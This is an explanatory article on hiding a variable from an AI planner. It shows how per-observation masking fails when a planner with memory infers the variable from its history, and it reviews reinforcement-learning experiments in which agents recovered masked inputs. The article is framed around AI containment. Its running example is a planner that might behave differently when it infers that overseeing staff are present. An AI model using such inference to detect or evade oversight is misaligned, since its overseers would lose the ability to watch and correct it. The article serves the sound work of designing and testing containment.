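# Hiding a variable from an AI planner: masking single observations and removing information from the whole history

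## What a planner observes, remembers and infers

An AI planner is a system that chooses actions one after another, using what it has observed so far. Examples include the software that steers a warehouse robot or runs a large building's air conditioning. Designers sometimes want to hide a particular fact about the world from the planner. This fact is called the protected variable, written S. Masking deletes or blanks S in every observation and leaves the rest of the world unchanged. History-level removal is stricter, requiring every sequence of observations and actions to have the same probability whatever value S takes. Masking does not guarantee history-level removal, because a planner with a memory can often infer S from how its observations relate to each other over time. Both ideas are based on a standard mathematical model of acting with incomplete information.

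### The decision process

That model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, introduce it with a robot in an office building. Its moves sometimes fail, its sensors sometimes take a T-junction for an L-junction, and many corridors look alike. The robot never reads its position off directly and has to estimate it. The model has five parts:

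- The state x is everything about the world that matters for what happens next. (Most papers write s for the state, a letter that would collide with S.)
- The action a is what the planner does at a step. The transition function T(x, a, x′) gives the probability that the world ends up in state x′ when the planner takes action a in state x.
- The observation o is what the planner receives.
- The observation function O(x′, a, o) gives the probability of receiving o after action a has brought the world to x′.
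- The reward R(x, a) is a number that scores taking action a in state x. The planner tries to collect as much expected reward as it can over time, usually with a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, so knowing earlier states would add nothing. The observation does not have this property, because it may be the same in many different states or may be wrong.

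The reward is formally separate from the observation, but the planner usually receives both. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2016) notes that most modern reinforcement learning systems, which learn by trial and error from a reward signal, are assumed to have direct access to the reward even when they can observe the rest of the world only in part. For the purpose of hiding a variable, "observation" therefore has to cover everything that reaches the planner at a step, including rewards, error messages and each item's arrival time. Under a narrower definition, a designer could blank a sensor and leave the same information in the reward.

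### History, policy and memory

The history at step t is the full sequence of observations and actions up to that point, hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ). A policy is a rule that picks the next action from the history. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) use this definition in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*.

A planner that acts only on its latest observation must choose its action in the same way in every state that looks the same. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Spaan, 2012), a textbook chapter, shows how much reward this can lose, using an example from a 1994 paper by Singh and colleagues. The world has two states, and the planner receives the same observation in both. In state 1, action 1 moves the world to state 2 and earns a reward of r, while action 2 leaves the state unchanged and earns −r. In state 2 the actions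 are swapped. Suppose r = 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Over an unlimited run, a planner without memory that always repeats one action earns at best −8, because it receives one reward and then a penalty at every later step. If it instead picks between the actions at random with equal probability, it earns 0 on average. A planner that remembers its last action can alternate between the two. At worst its first action is wrong and it earns 8, compared with 10 for a planner that observes the state directly.

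In this example, the sensors provide no useful information. The planner can infer that the world is in state 2 because it remembers taking action 1, which leads to state 2 from either starting point. The history therefore has to include actions as well as observations.

### Belief

Histories grow without limit, so the theory compresses them into a belief b, the probability distribution over the hidden state given the history: b(x) = Pr(x | hₜ). "Belief" is only a technical term here for a list of probabilities that add up to 1. If S is part of the state, the planner should assign each value of S a probability equal to the sum of b(x) over all states with that value.

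When the planner takes action a and then receives o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one:

b′(x′) = O(x′, a, o) · Σₓ T(x, a, x′) b(x) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum on the right uses the old belief to predict how probable each state is after the action. The factor O then weights each state by the probability of the received observation in that state. Dividing by Pr(o | a, b), the overall probability of that observation, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

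In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, a tiger is behind one of two doors, left or right with equal probability, and a reward is behind the other. The planner can open a door or listen. Listening doesn't move the tiger, and it indicates the correct side with probability 0.85. Suppose the planner listens once and hears the tiger on the left.

- For "left": 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425.
- For "right": 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075.
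- The total is 0.5, so the new belief in "left" is 0.425 / 0.5 = 0.85.

If the planner listens a second time and hears the tiger on the left again, the two products are 0.7225 and 0.0225, and the belief rises to 0.97. If the second sound comes from the right instead, the belief returns to 0.5.

In this problem, the reward is -100 for opening the wrong door, 10 for opening the right one and -1 for each time the planner listens. Kaelbling and colleagues computed the best long-run policy, which is to listen until the tiger has sounded twice more on one side than on the other. When they cut the reliability of listening from 0.85 to 0.65, the required lead rose to five. At that reliability, a lead of five gives a belief of about 0.96 that the tiger is on that side, so the planner listens longer but is nearly as sure as before when it opens a door.

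The tiger stays put, so the transition half of the rule leaves the belief unchanged. It changes the belief a lot in Spaan's example of a robot in a circular corridor with 26 positions and three identical doors. The robot moves forward, its sensor reports a door, and the belief concentrates on the three doors without strongly favouring any one of them. The robot moves forward again, and the sensor reports another door. Because the doors are unevenly spaced, only one position fits both reports well, and the belief concentrates there. On the third move the sensor reports plain corridor, which fits many positions, so the belief spreads out.

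A planner learns nothing from an observation only if that observation is equally likely in every state the planner still considers possible. Spaan describes the extreme case, in which two states both produce the same reading with certainty. If the planner assigns each state a probability of 0.5, the update multiplies both probabilities by the same number, normalization cancels that number, and the probabilities stay at 0.5 as long as the state doesn't change. Masking is meant to meet this equal-likelihood condition for each observation separately.

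Few real planners carry out the calculation. It requires knowing T and O, and Lambrechts and colleagues note that it is generally intractable when the set of states is large or continuous. Practical learning systems instead take the history as input, often through a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal memory from one step to the next. The belief still matters to designers. When computed correctly, it is a sufficient statistic, meaning that no further detail of the past would add information about the current state. It therefore limits what any planner with that history and that knowledge of the world could conclude.

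### Entropy and mutual information

Saying how much a history gives away takes a unit, and information theory supplies the bit. The entropy of a variable measures how uncertain it is:

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

A fair coin has two outcomes, each with probability ½. Since log₂ ½ = −1, its entropy is ½ + ½ = 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 85% of the time has an entropy of 0.61 bits, and a coin with two heads has zero entropy.

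The mutual information between S and some other quantity Y is the average drop in the entropy of S when one learns Y:

I(S; Y) = H(S) − H(S | Y)

A fair coin is tossed behind a screen, and an assistant calls out a result. If the assistant always calls the true result, the call removes all uncertainty about the coin, so the mutual information between the coin and the call is 1 bit. If the assistant tosses a second coin and calls that result instead, the mutual information is 0. If the assistant calls the true result 85% of the time, 0.61 bits of uncertainty remain after either call, so the call gives 0.39 bits. The tiger problem has the same probabilities, so listening once also gives 0.39 bits. Listening twice gives about 0.60 bits in total, less than twice as much, because the second observation partly repeats the first.

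The mutual information between S and Y is zero exactly when they are independent, meaning that learning Y never changes the probability of any value of S. It captures every kind of dependence, including kinds that a correlation coefficient misses. Hiding S from a planner with a memory requires zero mutual information between S and the whole history hₜ, which is a stronger condition than zero mutual information between S and each single observation.

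### Containment by limiting information

The wish to keep facts from an AI system comes largely from work on containment, putting barriers around a system so that researchers can test it safely. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) lists requirements for a container that could hold an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with human-level ability at most cognitive tasks. One requirement is that the container prevent unintended input channels as well as output channels. For example, a system might read deleted files from the free space of a disk, or store information that persists from one test to the next.

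*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) treats information as something to contain in its own right, because a system trying to escape could use personal details about the researchers, books on psychology or negotiation, or manuals for the hardware it runs on. The paper acknowledges that withholding such material resembles "security through obscurity", a term security engineers use disparagingly, but it identifies an important difference: "researchers have control over all of the information that the contained AGI learns from". Hiding a fact from a contained system should therefore be easier than keeping a secret in ordinary deployed software.

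They grade the measures by how much burden each puts on developers. Light containment means withholding sensitive material from the system, perhaps with a content filter to catch any that slips into a large dataset. Medium containment lets the system interact only with a virtual environment that holds as few clues as possible about the outside world. Heavy containment would require running all of the system's computations inside a virtual world and proving that nothing significant about the real world can be deduced from a full description of the virtual one. They doubt that anyone can get such a proof.

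Others had proposed similar ideas earlier. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) counts limits on information as a form of "stunting", the deliberate weakening of a system. The reading guide *Superintelligence 13* summarises his caution that a strong AI may infer much from little information. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues briefly propose adversarial blinding, which would use adversarial training techniques to stop an agent from having mutual information with some part of its environment, or at least penalise it for having any. They wanted this mainly to keep an agent from learning how its reward is generated and then exploiting the mechanism, and offered it as a preliminary suggestion, without an experiment. Later writers used "input boxing" to mean limits on what goes into a system rather than what comes out, and argued from control theory that such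 limits could constrain an agent however intelligent it is.

Researchers can plausibly control everything a contained system learns from in the sense of choosing its inputs, but it is much less plausible that they can choose what can be concluded from those inputs. Babcock and colleagues partly concede this themselves, saying that a system able to run experiments might work out its environment "the hard way, as humanity has". They also report an open disagreement over how much data that would take. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has speculated that a superintelligent mind could learn much of how the world works from a very small amount, while Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, has argued that this takes a great deal of gradual observation.

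### The cooling example

One example is a planner that controls a building's cooling. Every few minutes it receives temperature readings and equipment status, then sets the chillers for the next interval. Its reward falls when the building uses more energy and when rooms get too warm. One of those rooms is the control room, from which staff can override the planner. The designer wants to hide from the planner whether anyone is in there, because it could otherwise act differently when staff are present.

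Let S be 1 if the control room is staffed and 0 if it is empty. A fair coin toss sets S each morning, and S stays fixed for the day. Its entropy is therefore 1 bit, and the planner's belief that the room is staffed starts at 0.5. An occupancy sensor used to report S at every step. A single reading would have moved that belief to 0 or 1, revealing the full bit.

The designer has deleted that sensor from the planner's input, which changes the decision process's observation function O but not its transition function T. The staff, the room and the chillers still affect one another in the same way, and the planner still receives temperatures, equipment status, rewards and error messages from the same building.

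## How a history can reveal what every observation hides

Without the occupancy sensor, the cooling planner still receives temperature readings, and two of them can reveal S. In the simplest, artificial case, the first reading of the day, O₀, is warm or cool with equal probability, whether or not the control room is staffed. The second, O₁, differs from the first exactly when the room is staffed. Perhaps staff open the vents when they find the building warm and close them when they find it cool, while without staff nothing changes. The planner chooses the same chiller setting every time, so its actions make no difference.

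### Two temperature readings

S and the first reading are two independent coin tosses, so there are four equally likely days:

| Control room | First reading O₀ | Second reading O₁ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty (S = 0) | warm | warm | ¼ |
| Empty (S = 0) | cool | cool | ¼ |
| Staffed (S = 1) | warm | cool | ¼ |
| Staffed (S = 1) | cool | warm | ¼ |

A warm first reading occurs in two rows, one with the room empty and one with it staffed, so it leaves the belief that the room is staffed at 0.5. A cool first reading does the same, and so does the second reading taken alone. But each combination of the two readings occurs in only one row, so together they show whether the room is staffed.

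| What the planner receives | Belief that the room is staffed | Information about S |
|---|---|---|
| First reading only | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| Second reading only | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| Both readings | 0 if they match, 1 if they differ | 1 bit |

A designer who compared individual readings from staffed and empty days would find the same share of warm readings in both groups and might conclude that the deletion had worked.

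This rule is called exclusive or (XOR), and it outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) treats it as the standard example of synergistic information, which a set of variables carries jointly but none carries alone. *Functional Information Decomposition* (2025) works through a less extreme case, the AND function, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. Each input alone gives 0.311 bits about the output, and the two together give 0.811, which is 0.189 more than the sum, so a designer who measured inputs like these separately would notice a leak but underestimate it.

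Checking pairs of readings as well as single ones would catch the XOR rule, but some rules show up only in larger groups. *Hierarchical Quantification of Synergy in Channels* (2015) extends the example to three inputs, where the output depends on whether the number of 1s is odd. All three inputs together give 1 bit of information about the output, and no single input or pair gives any.

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) showed how to split a secret into any number of pieces so that small groups of them reveal nothing about it. The method uses a polynomial of degree k − 1 whose value at zero is the secret and whose other coefficients are random. Each piece is the polynomial's value at a different nonzero point, computed modulo a prime number. Any k pieces determine the polynomial and therefore the secret. With k − 1 pieces, every possible secret still fits exactly one polynomial, and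 all of them are equally likely. If a history consisted of 20 such pieces with k = 6, a tester could examine all 15,504 groups of five and find 0 bits of information about the secret in each. Observations of a building don't encode its occupancy this way, but the construction shows that testing only small groups of observations can't, in general, guarantee that the whole history hides a variable.

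### Why the history carries at least as much

The general relationship follows from the definition of mutual information. Write I(S; Y | X) for the information that Y gives about S to someone who already knows X, averaged over the values of X. This is the conditional mutual information, and it equals H(S | X) − H(S | X, Y). The information in X and Y together then splits into two parts:

I(S; X, Y) = H(S) − H(S | X, Y)
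= [H(S) − H(S | X)] + [H(S | X) − H(S | X, Y)]
= I(S; X) + I(S; Y | X)

This is the chain rule. Neither part can be negative, because mutual information never is and the second part is an average of mutual informations. Now let X be the single observation Oₜ and let Y be everything else in the history hₜ. The chain rule gives

I(S; hₜ) = I(S; Oₜ) + I(S; rest of hₜ | Oₜ) ≥ I(S; Oₜ)

No history can remove more uncertainty about S than there was to begin with, so the full ordering is

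0 ≤ I(S; Oₜ) ≤ I(S; hₜ) ≤ H(S)

Cundy and Ermon (2020) state the same ordering in *Privacy-Constrained Policies via Mutual Information Regularized Policy Gradients* for actions that reveal sensitive states to an outside observer. In the two-reading example, I(S; Oₜ) is 0 for each reading, but after the second reading I(S; hₜ) is 1 bit, which equals H(S). The history can therefore reveal all of S even when each observation alone reveals nothing about it.

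If the whole history carries no information about S, then no observation in it does either. But the history can carry information about S even when no single observation does, as the two readings show. A limit on the history also covers anything the planner computes from it, such as the internal memory of a recurrent network, because processing data cannot add information about S, however capable the planner is. A limit on single observations constrains only a planner that acts on its latest observation and keeps nothing from earlier ones.

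Adding up the single-observation figures doesn't fix the problem, because the sum can be too high or too low. When the planner listens twice in the tiger problem, the sum is 0.78 bits, but the planner gets only 0.60 bits. For the two temperature readings, the sum is 0, although together they give the planner 1 bit.

### Which terms have to vanish

Applying the chain rule one step at a time, in the order in which the planner receives its observations, gives the correct sum:

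I(S; hₜ) = I(S; O₀) + I(S; O₁ | h₀, A₀) + … + I(S; Oₜ | hₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁)

Each term is the information that a new observation adds to the earlier history, which includes the action just taken. A complete expansion would also have a term for each action, but those terms are zero because the policy picks the action from the history, possibly using random numbers unrelated to S. If staff overrode the planner and the history recorded the setting they had applied, that entry would have to count as an observation, because the planner would not have chosen it.

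In the two-reading example, the first term is 0. If the first reading was warm, S is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the second reading determines its value, so it adds 1 bit. The same is true after a cool first reading, so the second term, which averages over both cases, is 1 bit. In the tiger problem, the terms are 0.39 and 0.21 bits.

No term is negative, so a later observation cannot cancel an earlier leak, and the total is zero only if every term is zero. Many small terms can also add up, as *Quantifying Differential Privacy under Temporal Correlations* (2016) found for repeated data releases that each leak little.

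The unconditional quantity I(S; Oₜ) is the wrong target because it measures how much an observation reveals to a planner with no history, whereas by step t the planner has already received hₜ₋₁. Before the first temperature reading, a cool second reading has probability ½ whether or not the room is staffed. After a warm first reading, it has probability 1 if the room is staffed and 0 if it is empty. To hide S, the observation must have the same probability under every value of S after each possible history, and masking checks this only for a planner with no history.

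A non-zero term identifies the step at which information arrives, but blanking a different step may also stop it. The chain rule assigns the whole bit to the second temperature reading, yet blanking the first would protect S equally well, because the second alone reveals nothing about S.

Privacy researchers have encountered the same distinction. *Active Privacy-Utility Trade-off Against Inference in Time-Series Data Sharing* (2022) describes two established methods, differential privacy and k-anonymity, as designed to protect a single point in a time series without considering correlations over time, although some later work on differential privacy does consider them. It contrasts both methods with information-theoretic privacy, which considers the statistics of the entire series.

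*Privacy-Enhanced Architecture for Occupancy-based HVAC Control* (2016) describes how an insider could infer people's movements from the occupancy data used to control a building's heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC). The researchers combined the movements of four people through a 15-zone office into occupancy data without names. An insider who also has the building directory and knows how likely each person is to move from one zone to another can calculate each person's most probable path, even though no single entry in the data contains a name.

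### Estimating a masked velocity

Motion is a less artificial example. In *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, Hausknecht and Stone (2015) point out that one frame of the video game Pong shows the ball's position but not its velocity, and that a recurrent network can make up for this by combining frames over time.

Suppose a planner tracks a cart moving in a straight line at constant velocity, and the designer has blanked the speedometer. A sensor reports the cart's position every 0.1 s, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 0.01 m. If the cart could have started anywhere, a single position reading gives no information about its velocity.

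With two positions, the planner can divide the distance between them by 0.1 s. Both positions contain errors, so the difference has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.01 ≈ 0.014 m, and the velocity estimate has one of 0.14 m/s. With more positions, the planner can plot them against time and fit a straight line by least squares, which makes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the readings and the line as small as possible. The slope of the line is the velocity. CMU's *The Method of Least Squares for Simple Linear Regression* (2015), a set of lecture notes, gives the variance of a fitted slope as

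Var(slope) = σ² / (n · s²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the errors, n is the number of readings and s² is the variance of the times at which they were taken. The product n · s² is the sum of the squared differences between each reading's time and the average time. For readings 0.1 s apart, it grows quickly:

| Readings | Time covered | n · s² | Standard deviation of the velocity estimate |
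|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 s | 0.005 s² | 0.14 m/s |
| 5 | 0.4 s | 0.10 s² | 0.032 m/s |
| 10 | 0.9 s | 0.825 s² | 0.011 m/s |
| 20 | 1.9 s | 6.65 s² | 0.0039 m/s |

Within two seconds, the estimate becomes about 36 times as precise, mostly because the positions span a longer time. The first and last of the twenty positions alone would give an estimate to within about 0.0074 m/s, and using the eighteen in between roughly halves that error.

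The difference matters if the velocity reveals some other fact. Suppose loaded carts travel at 1.00 m/s and empty ones at 1.05 m/s, half the carts are loaded, and the errors follow a normal distribution. A planner with two positions could correctly guess whether a cart is loaded about 57% of the time. With twenty positions, it would be wrong less than once in a billion guesses.

These figures depend on the assumptions behind the formula. A sensor that always reads 5 cm too far doesn't affect the speed estimate, because a constant offset shifts the fitted line without changing its slope. An error that drifts steadily does change the slope, and more readings would not correct that. If the cart speeds up or slows down, a long fit gives only an average speed. But a designer who wanted to rely on sensor error to hide the speed would have to raise the error in each position from 1 cm to about 36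 cm to bring the error in the twenty-reading estimate back up to 0.14 m/s.

### When masking is enough

Masking does suffice when the remaining observations do not depend on S, given the past. This can be proved by writing out the probability of a history for a given value of S:

Pr(hₜ | S) = Pr(o₀ | S) × ∏ₖ π(aₖ₋₁ | hₖ₋₁) × Pr(oₖ | hₖ₋₁, aₖ₋₁, S)

The product runs over the steps k = 1 to t, and π is the policy. The policy's factors do not contain S, because the planner acts only on the history. If every observation factor is also the same for all values of S, then the whole product is too, which is the definition of history-level removal.

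The condition is met, for example, when the world splits into two separate parts, with S in one and everything the planner can still observe in the other. The observable part must start out independent of S and develop without any influence from it. In the cooling example, the control room would need its own cooling system, its own electricity meter and near-perfect insulation from the other rooms. Its staff could not touch any equipment whose status the planner receives. Deleting the occupancy sensor would then be enough.

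The condition also has to hold for every action the planner might take. While the chillers hold each room at a fixed temperature, the readings might be the same on staffed and empty days. But if the planner turned the chillers down for an hour, the control room could warm up faster on staffed days.

Real buildings are rarely so well separated, because people give off heat, moisture and carbon dioxide. Farjadnia, Eshkofti and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizability of Learning-based Occupancy Detection in Residential Buildings (extended version)*, trained three kinds of model to detect whether a student apartment in Stockholm was occupied, using measurements taken every 30 seconds. They tested the models on about four months of later data from the same apartment. With carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity, the models were right 82% to 84% of the time, compared with 60% for always guessing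 "occupied". Without carbon dioxide, which the cooling planner does not receive either, the best model was right 71% of the time.

That result shows more clearly that the readings depend on occupancy than that memory helps. Without carbon dioxide, a logistic regression that used only the current temperature, humidity and season did about as well as a recurrent network that used a sequence of readings. In that apartment, masking would have failed even for single observations. The occupant also came and went, and most stays lasted less than an hour. In the cooling example, S is fixed for the day, so a planner could combine many hours of readings about the same value. But a large, well-ventilated control room might give weaker signals than a small apartment.

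There are also mathematical reasons to expect leaks. Control theorists call a system observable if its outputs over time determine its full state. *Avoiding observability singularities in output feedback bilinear systems* (2019) notes that this property is generic for linear systems, meaning roughly that almost every linear system has it. Takens' embedding theorem (1981) gives a related result for nonlinear systems. As stated in *Measure-Theoretic Time-Delay Embedding* (Botvinick-Greenhouse, Oprea and colleagues, 2024), the theorem covers smooth deterministic systems with a d-dimensional state, from which a single number is recorded at regular intervals. Under some technical conditions, and for a generic choice of what to record, a list of 2d + 1 successive values corresponds one-to-one to the full state. For a three-dimensional state, seven readings of one quantity would be enough to recover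 every variable, including one the designer has masked.

*Delay-coordinate reconstruction and conditional-moment causal diagnostics in stochastic systems* (Ohkubo, 2026) illustrates this with the Lorenz system, a chaotic system of equations in three variables. Ohkubo keeps only one variable and plots each of its values against two earlier ones. The resulting shape looks different from the path of the full system, but the two correspond point by point.

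A generic result allows exceptions, and a deliberately masked set of sensors could be one. It is an exception if S affects nothing else in the world. However, in the theorem's noise-free setting, an arbitrarily small change in what the sensors record, such as a slight sensitivity to S, can make the full state recoverable.

Noise weakens the conclusion. Botvinick-Greenhouse and colleagues stress that the classical theorem assumes deterministic dynamics and perfect measurements. The theorem also describes a system with no planner acting on it. Ohkubo argues that when the system itself is random, a list of past readings generally gives a probability distribution over the hidden state instead of a single point. A very slight dependence on S might then shift the planner's belief very little. But history-level removal requires the belief about S to stay exactly where it started, so a shift from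 0.5 to 0.7 violates it even though the planner is still uncertain.

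## Experiments in which learning agents recovered masked variables

The calculations so far show the most that a planner could infer from its history, but not whether a trained planner would learn to infer that much. Reinforcement learning researchers have tested this many times, because deleting part of the state is an easy way to make a task harder. Their planners, called agents, start with no knowledge of the task. Training adjusts an agent's neural network to increase its return, the total reward it collects in one run.

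These researchers wanted their agents to make up for the missing information and weren't trying to keep anything secret. They judged the agents mostly by their returns, which are weaker evidence of recovery than they seem.

### Frames and pixels blanked at random

An early example uses the Deep Q-Network (DQN), a system that learned to play dozens of Atari games from the screen. A DQN estimates the return from each available action and picks the one with the highest estimate. It normally receives the last four frames, which are enough to show how fast the ball in Pong is moving. Hausknecht and Stone made Pong harder by blanking each frame with probability 0.5.

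Hausknecht and Stone compared two networks on this flickering version. The first, a DQN, received the last ten frames at once. The second received one frame at a time and had a layer of long short-term memory (LSTM) units, a common type of recurrent network, in place of one ordinary layer. They trained it on sequences of ten steps, so both networks had the same ten frames to learn from.

An agent needs at least two visible frames to estimate the ball's velocity. Of the 1,024 equally likely patterns of visible and blank frames in a ten-frame history, only 11 have fewer than two visible frames, so the velocity could be estimated from the history about 99% of the time. Game scores range from −21 to 21, and the recurrent network averaged 12.1 while the ten-frame DQN averaged −9.9.

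Hausknecht and Stone also looked for the sequences of frames that made individual LSTM units most active. One unit responded when the agent missed the ball, another when the ball bounced off a paddle, and a third when it bounced off a wall. A bounce is a change of direction, so the network could detect it only by combining frames.

Pong was unusual, because across ten flickering games the recurrent network had no systematic advantage, and in the shooting game Beam Rider it scored 618 against the DQN's 1,686. But the DQN also saw past observations through its stack of frames, and some of its filters responded to the ball's velocity. A designer who wants to hide a variable should therefore count a buffer of recent observations as memory, even if the network has no recurrent layer.

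In another test, Hausknecht and Stone trained both kinds of network on nine ordinary games and introduced the flickering only afterwards. Both networks lost much of their score, but the recurrent one kept a larger share of its score at every level of flickering. An agent can therefore cope to some extent with missing observations even if none were missing during training.

*Missingness-MDPs* (2026) studies missing inputs in general, using decision processes in which the agent sometimes sees a blank symbol in place of individual state features. To act well, the agent needs to know how the chance of a blank depends on the state. No method can learn this from recorded histories in every POMDP, but the paper identifies types of missingness for which it is possible. Its method then computes a policy that, with high probability, performs within a chosen margin of the best one.

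A pattern of blank readings can be informative. Suppose a faulty temperature sensor in the cooling example drops out 90% of the time when the control room is staffed and 10% of the time when it is empty. A planner that had learned these rates would raise its estimated probability that the room is staffed from 0.5 to 0.9 after a single blank reading.

Random blanking during training may improve an agent's predictions. Islam and Huber (2026), in *Dynamics-Aligned Representation Learning under Induced Partial Observability*, trained networks to predict how a scene would change after each action. At every step they hid random patches of the image, leaving anywhere from almost none to almost all of it visible. An agent that planned with these networks did better on three of four control tasks than one whose network had trained on complete images, and about equally well on the fourth. Islam and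 Huber removed the masks for the evaluation, so they did not test whether the agent could recover a permanently hidden variable. Their result does suggest that a designer who blanks sensors only some of the time could end up with a planner that is better at inferring the missing information.

### Robots with positions or velocities deleted

Masking usually deletes the same variable at every step. Han, Doya and Tani (2019) did this in *Variational Recurrent Models for Solving Partially Observable Control Tasks*, using simulated robots that had to move forward as fast as possible without falling over. They made two masked versions of each task, one without velocities and one with only velocities. The table gives the number of values the agent received at each step.

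| Robot | Full input | Velocities deleted | Only velocities kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Walker (two legs) | 22 | 13 | 9 |
| Ant (four legs) | 28 | 17 | 11 |

The researchers also masked variables in two simpler tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum. An agent without memory failed on the masked versions of both. An agent with an LSTM layer learned some of them well and others less well. An agent using the researchers' own method learned all of them. This method trains a separate recurrent model to predict the next observation and reward, then passes that model's internal state to the agent along with the current observation.

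On the walking robots, the two agents with memory did about equally well when velocities were missing. Han and colleagues attribute this to the ease of estimating velocities from successive positions. Recovering positions from velocities is harder, because adding up velocities gives the change in position but not the starting point. When only velocities were available, their method did much better than the plain LSTM. Their agent controlled the velocity-only Hopper about as well as an agent with the full input, even though the recurrent model's predictions of what would happen next were imperfect.

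Another task hid the agent's progress through a sequence. A wheeled robot had to visit three targets in a fixed order, and its sensors gave the distance and angle to each target but not which one came next. The new method succeeded almost every time, and the LSTM agent eventually did about as well. A third method struggled, and Han and colleagues attribute this to its choosing actions from only a few recent observations.

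In *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2022) tuned ordinary recurrent agents more carefully than before and compared them with six specialised methods on 21 tasks from the papers that had introduced those methods. The recurrent agents did better on 18 of the tasks, which challenged the impression left by earlier results that hard cases needed specialised methods.

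That count doesn't mean that the agents recovered a hidden variable in 18 of the 21 tasks, because the specialised methods were also designed to cope with missing information and some tasks involved other difficulties, such as delayed rewards. In eight of the 21, the agent controlled a robot and observed only positions or only velocities. The recurrent agent beat the method of Han and colleagues on six of those eight. On two of the position-only robots, it reached over 80% of the return of an "oracle", an agent that also received the hidden variables. The more useful finding for a designer is that ordinary, widely available methods were enough.

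Other tasks in the set are closer to the cooling example because the hidden fact stays fixed for a whole run. In one group, a simulated robot's density and friction changed between runs, and the agent never observed either. Ni and colleagues found that their agent had a higher return than the specialised method on one of these robots, both on average and in the worst tenth of cases.

In the same study, giving past rewards to an agent that observed only a Walker's positions raised its return from 981.6 to 1,345.0. This is an increase of 37%, although the paper describes it as up to 30%. Ni and colleagues suggest that the rewards helped reveal the robot's body velocity, and they found gains on other tasks with hidden velocities too. They didn't measure how well the agent could estimate the velocity, so their explanation is plausible but unproven.

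Changes that gave the agent no new information sometimes had larger effects. For an Ant agent that observed only positions, switching from one standard learning algorithm to another raised the return from 310.7 to 2,123.5. For a Walker agent that observed only velocities, shortening the training sequences from 64 steps to 5 raised the return from 121.4 to 264.3. A designer who had tested only the weaker version of either agent might have underestimated how much could be inferred from the remaining inputs.

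*Recurrent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chemotherapy Control under Partial Observability* (2026) found a similar pattern in agents that set drug doses. Memory gave little advantage when the agent received the full state and considerably more when its observations were incomplete and noisy. With incomplete observations, agents without memory did not improve consistently and often lost their early gains later in training.

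### Why a high return does not prove recovery

In experiments by Ni and colleagues, some oracles, which received the hidden variables, did worse than recurrent agents that never received them. Extra information cannot lower the best achievable return, because an agent can ignore it. Ni and colleagues believe the oracles did badly because they used training settings chosen for the recurrent agents.

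Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, examined this problem directly. They trained three agents on the masked robot tasks, repeating each experiment with 30 random seeds:

- an agent without memory that received the masked input;
- an agent without memory that received the full state;
- a recurrent agent that received the masked input.

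More often than not, the recurrent agent beat the one that received the full state. The position-only Ant and Walker were two examples.

The recurrent agent's lead over the agent with the full state does not show that it recovered everything the masks removed. The full state already contains all the information an agent needs to act optimally, so perfect recovery would only have let the recurrent agent match the agent that had it. The lead must have had another cause, and Tao and colleagues attribute it to the type of network. If a recurrent network is easier to train on these tasks for reasons unrelated to missing information, this could also explain some of the recurrent agent's lead over the memoryless agent with masked input.

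Another of their experiments supports this explanation. In RockSample, a rover uses an unreliable sensor to find out which rocks are worth collecting. Tao and colleagues gave one agent a complete record of its latest readings, so it didn't need memory. They still gave it a recurrent network, because recurrent networks learned better than memoryless ones. Wider networks also improved returns on the velocity-only Walker, and running more copies of a maze task in parallel generally improved returns on that task.

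The same problem would arise with the cooling planner. If a version with memory used 5% less energy than a version without, the saving alone wouldn't show why. The version with memory might have inferred whether the control room was staffed and adjusted the chillers accordingly, kept track of how much heat the walls had stored, or simply had a network that was easier to train.

Tao and colleagues therefore look for tasks that are "memory improvable", meaning that an agent performs better when it receives more of the state and other factors are roughly equal. If an agent with memory closes part of that performance gap, its improvement is more likely to come from recovered information. Among the masked robots, the velocity-only versions of Walker and HalfCheetah (a two-legged running robot) passed this test, and the researchers included both in a benchmark called POBAX.

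POBAX also includes a version of the survival game Crafter that crops the agent's inventory out of the image. An agent can still work out what it is carrying by remembering what it has collected and used. Tao and colleagues tested three methods with memory, two based on recurrent networks and one on a transformer. Across the benchmark, all three did better than agents without memory and worse than agents or reference policies with more information. This comparison is better evidence of recovery than a high return alone, but it is still indirect because the researchers inferred what the agents knew from how well they performed.

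### Comparing an agent's memory with the correct belief

Lambrechts and colleagues measured what the agent's memory contained. They chose tasks whose rules they knew so that they could work out what an ideal reasoner would believe after any given history. They then compared this belief with the numbers stored in the agent's recurrent network after the same history.

To estimate the mutual information between the two, they used a method called MINE (mutual information neural estimator). It trains a second network, T, to distinguish two kinds of pairs. In a matching pair, the memory and the belief come from the same history. In a shuffled pair, they come from different histories. If the memory contains no information about the belief, then matching and shuffled pairs have the same distribution and T cannot tell them apart. The estimate uses the inequality

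I(memory; belief) ≥ E_matching[T] − log E_shuffled[eᵀ]

Here E is an average over pairs of the given kind. Training adjusts T to maximize the right-hand side, which brings it closer to the true mutual information from below. If the logarithm is natural, dividing the result by 0.693 converts it to bits.

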